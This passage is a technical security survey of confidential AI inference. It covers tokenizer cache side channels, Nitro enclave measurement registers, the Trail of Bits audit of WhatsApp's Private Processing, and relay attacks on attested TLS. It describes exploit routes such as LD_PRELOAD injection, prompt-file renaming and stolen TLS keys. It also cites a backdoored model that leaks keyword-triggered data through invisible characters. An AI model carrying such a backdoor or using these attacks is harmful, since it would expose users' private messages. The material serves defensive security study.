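The parent would be better placed than such a stranger, for the same reasons that it can analyse traffic better than an eavesdropper. But Weiss and colleagues also tried their attack on the last-level cache and found it impractical. That cache is far larger and slower to check than L1, and the detokenizer's table is spread widely across it, so they could not check enough of it in the few microseconds that each lookup takes. Hornetz and colleagues got around this by using page faults to pause the program, but the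 parent cannot use page faults this way.

No published attack appears to have recovered data from a Nitro enclave through the shared cache. The nearest result, L1TF Reloaded, builds on a 2018 Intel flaw and concerns ordinary virtual machines. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that researchers tried it on AWS and Google Cloud. On AWS it leaked only non-sensitive host data, and Amazon, which partly funded the research, said it did not affect customers' data on the Nitro System. A cache attack on an enclave therefore remains possible in principle, but recovering a whole prompt that way looks considerably harder than it was on TDX.

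### Defences and their cost

#### Separate caches

An operator can keep the parent out of the enclave's L3 cache by giving the enclave a whole NUMA node, the group of cores that shares that cache. The parent's cores must then come from another node, so the operator has to rent more than one full node, which is more than half of a two-node server. Trail of Bits calls this inefficient and costly. It would be less wasteful for a large model that needs all those cores anyway.

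Some Intel processors can instead divide the L3 cache between programs. Trail of Bits suggests experimenting with this but does not know whether someone could change the division while an enclave is running. If so, the division would be useless against a hostile parent.

The clinic cannot see how the operator has arranged the cores. Trail of Bits therefore advises developers who use either method to include it in the enclave's attestation.

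#### Constant-time code

Constant-time code takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. AWS gives the example of a password check that compares one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the characters one by one. For a six-digit code, the attacker needs at most 60 guesses instead of up to 1,000,000. A constant-time version always checks all six digits.

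This matters on Nitro even if the caches are separate, because the parent can time the enclave's replies precisely. AWS's TLS library, s2n-tls, includes protections against such timing leaks, and AWS has checked these protections with formal proofs. Such protection adds negligible work for a password, but the simplest equivalent for a tokenizer would be to read the entire vocabulary for every lookup.

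#### Oblivious tokenization

Oblivious data structures hide which entry a program looks up without reading the whole table each time. Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into one and found that each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long. A lookup still took only microseconds, so they considered the slowdown acceptable for short prompts.

*OTRO* aims to make this practical for long prompts too. It starts from an older method, square-root ORAM, in which the program stores the table in a secret random order and adds dummy entries. After the program reads an entry, it keeps a copy in a separate store, which it scans in full at every lookup. If it needs the same entry again, it takes the copy and reads a dummy from the table, so an observer sees a new, apparently random position each time. When the dummies run out, the program must reshuffle the whole table.

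This method made the tokenizer 3.6 times slower without the shuffling and 114 times slower with it. To reduce this slowdown, OTRO keeps several shuffled copies of the table, which is possible because the vocabulary never changes. It uses one copy for lookups while reshuffling others in the background. OTRO also cuts long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one chunk while the main processor tokenizes the next.

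OTRO's developers tested it in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. With three of the four models, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as on the unprotected system for a 2,000-word prompt, though the wait was only about 260 milliseconds. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2% to 4% faster than the unprotected system, which tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU began. With the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on prompts above 16,000 words, because the GPU worked through the text faster than the processor could reshuffle. The tables needed another 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

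An observer can still count the lookups. The developers measured what this reveals using 20,000 real prompts, where identifying one chosen at random takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits. A prompt's length alone revealed 8.75 bits on average. The exact number of lookups revealed another 3.94, leaving 1.6 bits of uncertainty, or about three possible prompts. When OTRO added dummy lookups to round the count up, 5.5 bits of uncertainty remained, or about 46 prompts. Nearly all of the remaining leak came from the prompt's length. To hide that, the clinic's software would have to pad the note.

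In a Nitro enclave that runs the model on its own processors, the reshuffling would compete with the model for processor time. OTRO covers only the tokenizer and detokenizer. If the embedding table stays on the main processor, or the program skips inactive neurons, those lookups need separate protection.

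## What the measurement registers cover and what they leave out

A Nitro attestation contains several measurements, which the platform keeps in numbered slots called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Together they cover the enclave's kernel, its boot options and all the files in its image. They do not automatically cover anything the enclave receives after it starts, which in an AI service often includes the model.

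### Inside an enclave image file

AWS wrote a specification of the enclave image file (EIF) in June 2024, which Lib.rs (2024), a catalogue of Rust software, reproduces. The file begins with a 548-byte header, followed by up to 32 sections that each have a short header of their own. Developers usually start from a Docker image, a standard package that holds a program and the files it needs. AWS's command-line tool, nitro-cli, converts it into these sections:

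| Section | Contents | Registers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The Linux kernel | PCR0, PCR1 |
| Command line | The kernel's boot options | PCR0, PCR1 |
| First ramdisk | A small start-up program called init, and the driver for the Nitro Secure Module | PCR0, PCR1 |
| Second ramdisk | The application's files, its start command and its environment variables | PCR0, PCR2 |
| Signature (optional) | A certificate and a signature over PCR0 | PCR8 (the certificate only) |
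| Metadata | Notes about how and when the developer built the image | None |

A ramdisk is an archive of files that Linux unpacks into memory when it boots. The first ramdisk is the same for every application, and the second holds the files specific to the operator's service. The hypervisor places the ramdisks next to each other in the enclave's memory, and Linux treats them as a single file system.

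### The formulas

The registers that depend on the image are

PCR0 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA384(kernel ‖ command line ‖ all ramdisks))

PCR1 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA384(kernel ‖ command line ‖ first ramdisk))

PCR2 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA384(all later ramdisks))

PCR8 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ SHA384(signing certificate))

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output, 0⁴⁸ means 48 zero bytes, and ‖ means concatenation. The hash covers the sections in file order, without their headers. If the operator updates only its application, PCR0 and PCR2 change and PCR1 stays the same.

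PCR8 identifies who signed the image. It keeps its value when the same signer releases a new version, which makes updates easier. However, a clinic that checked only PCR8 would accept any program signed with the signer's key. Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that AWS's instructions had developers copy this key to an EC2 instance. The signing tool can now also use a key held in AWS's key management service, according to AWS's *nitro-cli sign-eif*.

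PCR3 and PCR4 describe the parent instance. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives commands for computing them, which amount to

PCR3 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ name of the parent's IAM role)

PCR4 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ the parent's instance ID)

An IAM role is a set of permissions that an AWS customer assigns to a machine. If an operator runs ten parent instances with the same role, all ten share one PCR3 value, but each has its own PCR4 value. Neither value depends on the enclave's code, so they are useful mainly in rules about which enclaves may use a key.

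A match on PCR0 shows that the hypervisor loaded the bytes the clinic expected, but not which source code produced them. Trail of Bits obtained the init program for one version of nitro-cli from an EC2 instance, from AWS's public code repository, and by building it from source. The three copies had different hashes. An auditor who had read the source would still have had to compare the compiled programs or trust AWS's copy.

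### Extending and locking a register

Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register, which means hashing new data together with the current value:

new value = SHA384(old value ‖ data)

A register starts as 48 zero bytes. Extending it once with the hash of the image's contents gives PCR0, and extending it once with the name of the role gives PCR3. A program could also extend an unused register, such as PCR16, with the hash of a model and then with the hash of its system prompt. A verifier who knew both hashes could repeat the calculation. Changing the order of the entries changes the result, and nobody can remove an entry, because that would require reversing the hash.

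The Nitro Secure Module accepts commands to read, extend and lock a register, as the code in Docs.rs' *turnkey_proofs 0.7.0* shows. Locking a register prevents further changes to it. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* numbers the registers from 0 to 31 and specifies that an attestation document contains all registers that are locked at signing. If a developer extends PCR16 but doesn't lock it, the document will omit its value.

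Locking also limits what an attacker can do after taking over the program. If the program has already recorded its model in PCR16 and locked the register, the attacker cannot change that record. If the register is still open, the attacker can add to it but cannot erase what is there.

An enclave started in debug mode, or with its console attached, reports registers filled with zeros. AWS does not give the reason, but real values would be dangerous. Debug mode doesn't change the image, so if PCR0 kept its normal value, the operator could start the genuine program in debug mode, pass the clinic's check and read anything the program printed. A verifier must therefore reject zeros. If a developer entered zeros as the expected values during testing and forgot to replace them, the verifier would accept any program running in debug mode.

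### When bytes move between ramdisks

The formulas join the sections without marking where one ends and the next begins. In a toy image, let the kernel be "KK", the command line "cc", the first ramdisk "init" and the second "app1". Someone then moves the letter "a" from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first:

| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| First ramdisk | init | inita |
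| Second ramdisk | app1 | pp1 |
| Data hashed for PCR0 | KKccinitapp1 | KKccinitapp1 |
| Data hashed for PCR1 | KKccinit | KKccinita |
| Data hashed for PCR2 | app1 | pp1 |

PCR0 is the same for both images, while PCR1 and PCR2 change. Trail of Bits considers the weakness dangerous but not currently exploitable, and recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well as PCR0. The weakness does little harm here partly because the hypervisor puts the ramdisks side by side in memory, so Linux reads the same bytes either way.

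Checking all three registers does not catch every such move. PCR1 covers both the command line and the first ramdisk, and PCR2 covers neither, so moving bytes between those two sections leaves all three values unchanged. The altered ramdisk would probably no longer unpack, because bytes would have been added or removed at its start. Hashing each section's length along with its contents would have made these moves detectable.

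### Unmeasured metadata and two parsers

No register covers the metadata section, and the hypervisor checks only that the section exists. The section records the build time, the build tool, details of the Docker image and any notes the developer adds, so an operator could write "independently audited" there without changing any measurement. Excluding it from the measurements is useful because the build time differs with every build and would otherwise change PCR0 even when the software was identical.

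Reviewers also need to be careful when reading an image, because the hypervisor's own parser determines what runs, and its code was not public when Trail of Bits studied it. AWS's *nitro-cli describe-eif* documents the public alternative, a nitro-cli command that prints a static description of the file, including its measurements. Trail of Bits altered valid images, tried to start them, and compared the results with the public parser's code.

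Unlike the public tool's parser, the hypervisor's parser followed the section count and positions given in the file's header. A specially made file could therefore produce different measurements in the tool and the hypervisor. Newer versions of the tool may have corrected this.

The mismatch does not let an operator forge an attestation, because the attestation contains the hypervisor's values. But if a reviewer inspected the harmless files that the public tool finds, then started the image and copied the measurements from the running enclave, the clinic would approve a program the reviewer had never seen. For images from an untrusted source, Trail of Bits recommends either rebuilding them from source or getting the measurements from the hypervisor. Rebuilding is safer, because the hypervisor provides the right hash but doesn't show what the image contains.

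### Launch measurements in SEV-SNP and TDX

SEV-SNP has a single 48-byte launch digest, which covers the memory that the hypervisor fills before the virtual machine starts. This is often just the virtual firmware. The digest covers the kernel and first ramdisk only if the measured firmware contains their hashes and checks them. Developers who want registers they can extend later have to add a virtual security chip in software. TDX has one register for the initial memory, MRTD, and four that software can extend while the machine runs, RTMR0 to RTMR3. The firmware and operating system normally use RTMR0 to RTMR2. A verifier therefore needs to know which component filled each register. The numbering is inconsistent even within AWS. In NitroTPM, its attestation system for ordinary EC2 instances, PCR0 and PCR1 always contain constant values, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*.

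### What enters after the measurement

Whatever arrives over the vsock after the launch leaves PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 unchanged, even if it alters what the program does.

A configuration file might turn on detailed logging, causing the measured program to write the clinic's notes to a log outside the enclave. Environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it starts, can change which code it loads. Nitro measures the variables that come from the Docker image, because they are in the second ramdisk, but not those that the parent sends later.

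The hypervisor also gives confidential virtual machines tables that describe their hardware. On Nitro, the parent does not supply the enclave's virtual hardware, so the parent has no such tables to tamper with.

The operator of an AI service may send in a system prompt, the model's weights or an adapter, which are inputs that ordinary software lacks. Any of these can change the summary the clinic receives.

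Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the rule that the program must either measure such inputs or treat them as hostile. Treating a setting as hostile is often practical. For example, a service can require the number of requests it processes at once to be a whole number between 1 and 64. But no comparable test can establish that a system prompt is harmless, let alone billions of weights. The program has to hash those inputs and either compare the hash with an approved value or report it to the verifier.

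### Measuring the clinic's model

Suppose the clinic has approved model A, which has 7 billion weights of two bytes each, or 14 GB in total. The weights are not in the image, because the parent could read them there. The enclave fetches them through the parent after it boots. Later, the operator or the model owner replaces the file with an altered model, B. Whether the clinic can detect this depends on the program in the image:

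| What the measured program does | With model A | With model B | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads any file it receives | PCR0 = *P* | PCR0 = *P* | Nothing about the model |
| Contains the hash of A, and stops if the file doesn't match | PCR0 = *Q* | The service does not start | Only A can be running |
| Hashes the file, extends PCR16 with the result and locks it | PCR0 = *R*, PCR16 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ *h*ₐ) | PCR0 = *R*, PCR16 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ ‖ *h*ᵦ) | Which file the program loaded |

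Here *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ are the hashes of the two files. With the first program, the attestation is valid and identical for both models, so PCR0 proves only that the clinic's note went to a program that runs whatever model it is given.

The second program contains *h*ₐ in its second ramdisk, so PCR0 covers the hash and, through it, the weights. The operator could remove the check, but that would change PCR0. However, every new model requires a new image, which the clinic must approve. The third program avoids this by keeping the same PCR0 for all models, but the clinic must check PCR16 against a list of hashes it accepts.

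A substitute model could leak information as well as make mistakes. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to add many invisible characters to its answer when the request contains certain keywords. In the clinic's case, model B could do this for every note that mentions HIV. The summary would look normal on screen, but the parent would see an unusually long encrypted answer.

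The program has to hash the same copy of the weights that it will use. If it hashed one download and then fetched the file again, the parent could supply different bytes the second time. At 500 MB per second, hashing 14 GB takes 28 seconds, and the program needs to do it only once per start.

The check should also include the tokenizer, the system prompt and any adapter. If the program locks PCR16 at start-up, the register cannot record adapters that the service loads later for different customers. The program could use other registers, but there are only 32. It could instead put the adapter's hash in a new attestation document, which has a field for data supplied by the enclave.

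If the model is secret, the clinic can use the hash to confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's or one an auditor has tested, but the hash alone does not show how the model behaves.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private inference

Before Meta launched Private Processing, WhatsApp's AI service on AMD's confidential virtual machines, it hired Trail of Bits to test whether attackers, including Meta's own engineers, could access users' messages. Six consultants worked a combined 12 weeks in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to deployed machines. They finished their report in August 2025, and Trail of Bits published a summary in April 2026.

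Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages while the service was processing them normally. But they identified 28 issues and rated eight high in severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Several of the most serious would have let an insider read messages while users' phones still accepted the attestation.

#### An injected environment variable

The host supplied each virtual machine with a disk image containing settings, certificates and proofs that Meta had registered the software publicly. The launch measurement did not cover this disk, and one file on it set environment variables for a program that ran during start-up.

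An insider could have used this file to set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before the program runs. The library could have come from the same disk if the insider named it "evil.json", because the start-up script copied every file ending in ".json" from the folder of proofs. The library would have run with root privileges and could have replaced the main service with a version that logged messages.

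Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Their values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, so they can't include the slashes in a file path.

#### Unmeasured hardware tables

ACPI tables describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. They can also contain small programs, which the operating system runs while it sets up each device. A hypervisor could add its own tables without changing the launch digest, because they were not in the memory that SEV-SNP measured.

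Hess and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a table describing a nonexistent device. The device's set-up routine wrote the value DEADBEEF to a particular address in the virtual machine's memory, and they found the value there after booting. An attacker could use the same access to read keys or alter the kernel.

Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on the open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the tables, and the bootloader checks the tables the hypervisor provides against that hash. An attacker who changed the expected hash would also change the measurement.

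#### A patch level reported by the firmware itself

WhatsApp required a minimum version of AMD's security firmware, but it read the version from the attestation report, which the firmware itself writes. An attacker could have taken an old chip, used a known flaw to install malicious firmware, and had it report the newest version.

AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key also contains the firmware version. Old firmware normally cannot derive the signing key for a newer version. Meta changed its software to require that the versions in the attestation report match those in the certificate. This check stops firmware that only reports a false version number, but it does not stop the BadFuse attack on AMD's Milan chips.

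#### Missing freshness

The attestation reports contained no random value from the user's phone, so the same report worked for any number of connections. An attacker who extracted a virtual machine's private TLS key could have kept using the key and its matching report on an ordinary server.

Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which engineers buy an AMD processor, run WhatsApp's genuine image on it outside Meta's data centre and extract the key with a malicious memory device. The engineers then set up a server inside Meta's network that impersonates the real service and records messages. Meta now includes a random number from each phone's TLS handshake in the attestation report, so a report from an earlier connection fails the check.

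#### The other high-severity issues

WhatsApp accepted attestations from any AMD chip with a valid certificate, even though signing keys from some compromised chips were freely available online. Meta began publishing a hash of the certificate for each chip it uses. Hess and colleagues considered this a partial fix, because outsiders still cannot confirm that the listed chips are sound.

Phones also failed to check which public log a proof came from. An insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this by restricting the phones to a set of trusted logs. It also added a missing check of the GPUs' attestations.

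The eighth issue was that outsiders could not rebuild the images from source. Hess and colleagues give the example of a developer who might alter the measured firmware so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. Normal tests would not reveal the change, and Meta would publish the new measurement as legitimate. The developer could then search for a malicious start-up file whose hash began with the same 4 bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts, a modest amount of work for a computer. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened control over the binaries it includes, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images when Hess and colleagues reviewed the fixes.

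### Faults in checking WhatsApp's models and prompts

Meta records hashes of its private model weights and prompts in a public log, but shows the files themselves only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. The virtual machines were supposed to check the files against the log before using them, but the audit found three weaknesses.

When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that its hash no longer matched, the checking program reported an error and failed. The main service started anyway, because the developers' instruction to wait for a successful check was missing from the image, and users had no way to notice. Meta corrected this, and tests showed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

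The service also loaded weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A reviewer may struggle to find this code if its author has disguised it. Meta switched to vLLM, which does not load models from pickle files.

The third weakness resembles the missing boundaries between Nitro's ramdisks. Meta hashed each file in a folder, put the hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result, but left out the names themselves. Hess and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts:

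| | Folder that reviewers see | Folder that the service loads |
|---|---|---|
| First file | summarize_long_conversations.json: "LONG PROMPT" | ignored.json: "LONG PROMPT" |
| Second file | summarize_short_conversations.json: "SHORT PROMPT" | summarize_long_conversations.json: "SHORT PROMPT" |

Both folders have the hash

SHA256(SHA256("LONG PROMPT") ‖ SHA256("SHORT PROMPT"))

The service would therefore use the short prompt for long conversations without failing the check. An insider cannot add new contents this way, but could include a harmful file under a name the service ignores, wait for the reviewers to overlook it, and then rename it.

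Meta left this issue unresolved, responding that private files cannot introduce unmeasured code and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder. The first point is weaker for an AI service than for ordinary software, because a different prompt or different weights can change the service's answers without adding any code.

### What Meta left unresolved

By the end of the reviews, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. Those four concerned the identity of the chips, the reproducibility of the images, some AMD security settings that Meta's kernel did not support, and an outdated version of OpenSSL, which Meta kept because the newest version was much slower.

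The remaining eight issues, all of low or informational severity, included the file-name problem. Meta had also not hidden the length of the model's answers, which makes the invisible-character attack possible. Two issues were ways to single out users by their region or by other data that WhatsApp collects, and another was sensitive data in logs on users' phones. The service had no protection against an attacker who records traffic now and decrypts it with a future quantum computer. Cloudflare, which runs the public log, could have rewritten the log's history by colluding with Meta.

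The last unresolved issue was that the tokenizer might leak messages through the processor's cache. Hess and colleagues rated this informational and did not attempt an attack. That rating now looks too low, because Hornetz and colleagues later recovered whole prompts from a tokenizer in a TDX virtual machine.

Trail of Bits concludes that the issues were gaps in implementation and deployment rather than fundamental flaws in trusted execution environments, and it expects other developers to make the same mistakes. The fixes mostly support this view, since Meta fixed the problems with environment variables, the version check and missing freshness in its own software, without changing AMD's chips. The hardware tables are a less clear case because SEV-SNP lets an untrusted hypervisor describe the machine's hardware but does not measure the description, so every developer who uses it has to close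 the same gap.

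## The attestation document and its link to the connection

A program inside a Nitro enclave can request an attestation document from the hypervisor. The document lists the enclave's measurements, and AWS's signature shows that they come from a real enclave. The clinic also needs to know that its connection leads to that enclave, not to someone who has a copy of the document.

### The nine fields

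AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* defines the document's format. The first six fields are mandatory and the last three are optional.

| Field | Contents | What the clinic can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Module ID | The identifier of the hypervisor module that issued the document | Keeping records |
| Timestamp | The time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | Rejecting old documents |
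| Digest | The name of the hash function, always SHA384 | Reading the registers correctly |
| PCRs | Every locked register | Identifying the software |
| Certificate | The certificate for the key that signed this document | Checking the signature |
| CA bundle | The certificates that link it to AWS's root certificate | Checking that the signing key belongs to AWS |
| Public key | A key from the enclave, up to 1,024 bytes | Encrypting data for the enclave |
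| User data | Anything the enclave's program wants to include | Linking the document to a connection or an answer |
| Nonce | A fresh random value chosen by the verifier | Detecting an old document |

AWS's format definition allows 1,024 bytes for the user data and the nonce, but its validation rules limit them to 512, so developers should stay within the lower limit.

The enclave's program supplies the last three fields, and the hypervisor signs them without interpreting them. A malicious program could insert another server's key. The clinic can therefore rely on these fields only after using the PCRs to identify the program that filled them in.

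### Checking the document

AWS describes the first five steps below and leaves the other three to each service.

| Step | What an attacker could do if the clinic skipped it |
|---|---|
| 1. Get AWS's root certificate in advance and compare its fingerprint with the published one | Create a false root certificate and sign documents under it |
| 2. Decode the document and check that each field has the right type and length | Send a malformed document that crashes or confuses the checking code |
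| 3. Follow the chain of certificates from the document's own certificate to the root | Sign a false document with a home-made certificate |
| 4. Check each certificate's dates and permitted uses | Keep using a stolen signing key after its certificate expires, or use it to certify new keys |
| 5. Verify the signature on the document | Change the measurements in a genuine document |
| 6. Compare the PCRs with the expected values, and reject zeros | Run a different program in a genuine enclave |
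| 7. Compare the nonce with the one the clinic sent | Reuse an old document |
| 8. Compare the key in the document with the key that protects the connection | Pass on a genuine enclave's document and read the note |

A developer who stopped after step 5 would accept any Nitro enclave in AWS's commercial regions, including one an attacker had rented to run their own program.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the CA bundle includes a copy of the root certificate. A checker that trusted this copy would accept any chain an attacker made up, so the checker must use the root certificate from step 1. AWS also tells developers to turn off revocation lists, which normally identify certificates that are no longer safe. If a signing key leaked, the clinic would have to wait for the key's certificate to expire or for AWS to announce the problem.

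Step 8 has failed in practice. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an advisory from August 2026 about Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential virtual machines. The platform's checking code could accept an SEV-SNP report with an empty or missing user data field. That field should have identified the server's key, so without it a genuine report could have passed whatever key the server used. The advisory rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

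### Replay, relay and diversion

An attestation document is not secret. The parent carries it, and every client receives a copy. An attacker can misuse a genuine document in three ways.

**Replay** means presenting an old document. Suppose the parent records a document on Monday, the operator replaces the enclave with an altered program on Tuesday, and the parent then sends the clinic Monday's document. The signature and PCRs are still correct. A nonce prevents this, because Monday's document cannot contain a random number that the clinic chose on Tuesday. AWS recommends using each nonce only once and giving it a short lifetime. Checking the timestamp instead is weaker, because the parent could still reuse a document within the permitted age.

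**Relay** means passing a fresh challenge to a genuine enclave and presenting its reply as one's own:

1. The clinic opens an encrypted connection, which ends at the parent without the clinic knowing.
2. The clinic sends a nonce, and the parent passes it to the genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a new document containing the nonce, and the parent forwards it.
4. The clinic finds the signature, PCRs and nonce correct and sends the note, which the parent decrypts.

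The parent can then send the note to the enclave and return a genuine summary, so the clinic notices nothing. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes the same attack, in which a malicious application forwards an attestation request to another, properly configured machine.

**Diversion** means redirecting the connection to a different machine that runs the same software but is under the attacker's control. The clinic is then connected to the machine that produced the document, so comparing keys doesn't reveal the diversion. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that an attacker could redirect attested connections to any such machine, regardless of location, because the protocols in the study never verified the server's identity. One compromised enclave could therefore endanger every client that accepts its software. In an example by Sardar (2025), the attacker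 has stolen one machine's attestation key, and the cloud provider diverts traffic to that machine.

On Nitro, anyone who has the image file can start an enclave with the same PCR0. That enclave would still protect the note from its parent, so an attacker would also need a flaw in the software to read the note. The clinic can exclude outsiders' copies by checking PCR3, which covers a role name that includes the operator's AWS account number. This check does not help if the attacker is the operator.

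### Attested TLS

Attested TLS prevents a simple relay by putting the enclave's TLS key in the attestation. On Nitro it could work as follows:

1. The enclave generates a TLS key pair and keeps the private key in its memory.
2. It requests a document with the clinic's nonce and a hash of the public key.
3. During the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption, the enclave signs a record of the messages so far with its private key.
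4. The clinic verifies that signature, hashes the public key it received, and compares the result with the hash in the document.

If the parent uses its own TLS key, the hash does not match. If it presents the enclave's public key instead, it cannot produce the signature in step 3.

The clinic could also encrypt the note with a key from the document's public key field. A parent that relayed the document would then receive only ciphertext. AWS warns that encryption alone does not prevent replay, so the parent could submit the same encrypted note again.

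Designs differ in when the enclave obtains its evidence, the general term for a signed attestation. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares the three options:

| When the enclave attests | Example | Changes needed | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | None to TLS, but some to how services issue certificates | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2 | Invasive changes to TLS | Relay, diversion |
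| After the handshake | A proposed internet standard based on "exported authenticators" | None to TLS | None known as of April 2026 |

All three also require changes to the application. Attesting before the handshake allows replay because the client has had no chance to send a nonce. Attesting during the handshake solves that problem, but TLS has no standard place for the nonce, so Cocos AI put 64 random bytes in the field where a browser normally puts the website's name.

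### CVE-2026-33697

CVE-2026-33697 is a relay flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on SEV-SNP and TDX. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. The underlying research also covers other products.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled attestation during the handshake in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. They tried seven choices of what the enclave puts in its evidence: a nonce from TLS itself, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the client's first message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. For each, they asked whether

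Client(*ev*, *x*) and Server(*ev*, *y*) together imply *x* = *y*

where *ev* is the evidence, and *x* and *y* are the secrets that the client and the enclave hold for their connections. In a relay, the clinic shares one secret with the attacker and the enclave shares another, so the same evidence goes with two different secrets.

The researchers tested this for three secrets that TLS produces in turn: the first shared secret, the key for the client's handshake messages, and the key for the client's application data, such as the clinic's note. Only the application-data key gives the clinic what it needs. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, reports that none of the existing products passed even the test for the first secret.

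#### What the attacker must already have

| What the evidence contains | Designs in this group | What a relay requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only a nonce from TLS | Meta's Private Processing, as first analysed | Control of the connection |
| A nonce and the server's public key | Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | Control of the connection and the enclave's TLS private key |

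The parent instance of a Nitro enclave always controls the enclave's connection. Meta's auditors did not find the relay attack, and Sardar points out that they did not use formal methods. They had described each of Meta's attestation reports as matching a particular TLS key, so a real attack on Meta's first design may also have required that key.

With the stolen private key, the attacker can pass the clinic's nonce to the enclave, collect evidence that identifies the enclave's key, and carry out its own handshake with the clinic. The attacker signs this handshake with the stolen key, so every check passes and the clinic shares its encryption secrets with the attacker.

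How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker could steal the key. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their old protocol was secure as long as the key stayed in the enclave. The protocol also created a new key for every connection, so an attacker had to obtain the key before the client gave up waiting. An attacker who could do that might also be able to read the note directly from memory.

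There are easier ways to get a key. A bug in the enclave's code could expose it, or the operator could supply it from outside the enclave. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make the key predictable. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. A service that uses one key for months is at greater risk, because a single theft would let the attacker relay connections until the service changed the key.

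*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats designs that include the server's certificate as robust and argues that, under its assumptions, stealing the key requires a physical attack. But Sardar and colleagues emphasise that an attacker does not need physical access. They disagree mostly about whether to assume that the software in the enclave protects its keys correctly.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also use severity scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They cite BadRAM, an earlier memory attack on AMD's chips, which scored 5.3, and TEE.fail, which received no score. This comparison is unconvincing because Intel and AMD treat the attack in TEE.fail as out of scope, so its missing score doesn't show that it is less harmful.

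#### The proposed repair

The researchers first proposed adding a cryptographic link to the signature that the server makes during the handshake. Miladinovic and colleagues report that this would protect the second of the three secrets, but not the key for application data. The researchers now recommend attesting after the handshake. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

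The client and server first complete a normal handshake. The client then sends a request containing a nonce, and both sides use a standard TLS function, the exporter, to derive a 32-byte value from the connection's secrets:

*e* = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", request, 32)

binding = Hash(public key ‖ *e*)

The enclave includes the binding in its evidence, and the clinic calculates the same value from its side of the connection. An attacker relaying the evidence has one connection with the clinic and another with the enclave, and the two connections have different secrets and so different values of *e*. Even with the stolen TLS key, the attacker cannot make the enclave's evidence match the clinic's connection. A Nitro enclave could put the binding in its user data.

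The draft requires the TLS software to run inside the enclave and the platform to measure it. Clients must also still check the server's ordinary certificate. This check makes it harder for an outsider to divert the connection, but a parent can obtain a valid certificate for its own domain. *TEE Anchor* proposes also checking that the machine belongs to the expected organisation.

Cocos AI adopted the exporter in version 0.9.0, according to Oina and Miladinovic in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype, and the developers of one of the three vulnerable IETF drafts withdrew it. In September another vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues wrote that month that Meta's service and Contrast were still vulnerable.

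The repair is not finished. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues said in July that the formal analysis of their design was still in progress, so the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than a proof would be. Applications also need a standard way to exchange the new messages, and a separate IETF draft proposes one.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers an alternative for services that cannot change their TLS software. When a connection opens, the server sends a one-time public value *Y* = *g*ʸ. It uses the secret exponent *y* to compute the encryption keys. The system puts a hash of *Y* in the evidence. An attacker who has only the stolen signing key does not know *y*, so they cannot use *Y* to read the traffic. The protected machine's kernel must correctly identify which connection sent *Y*.

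### The implementers' reply

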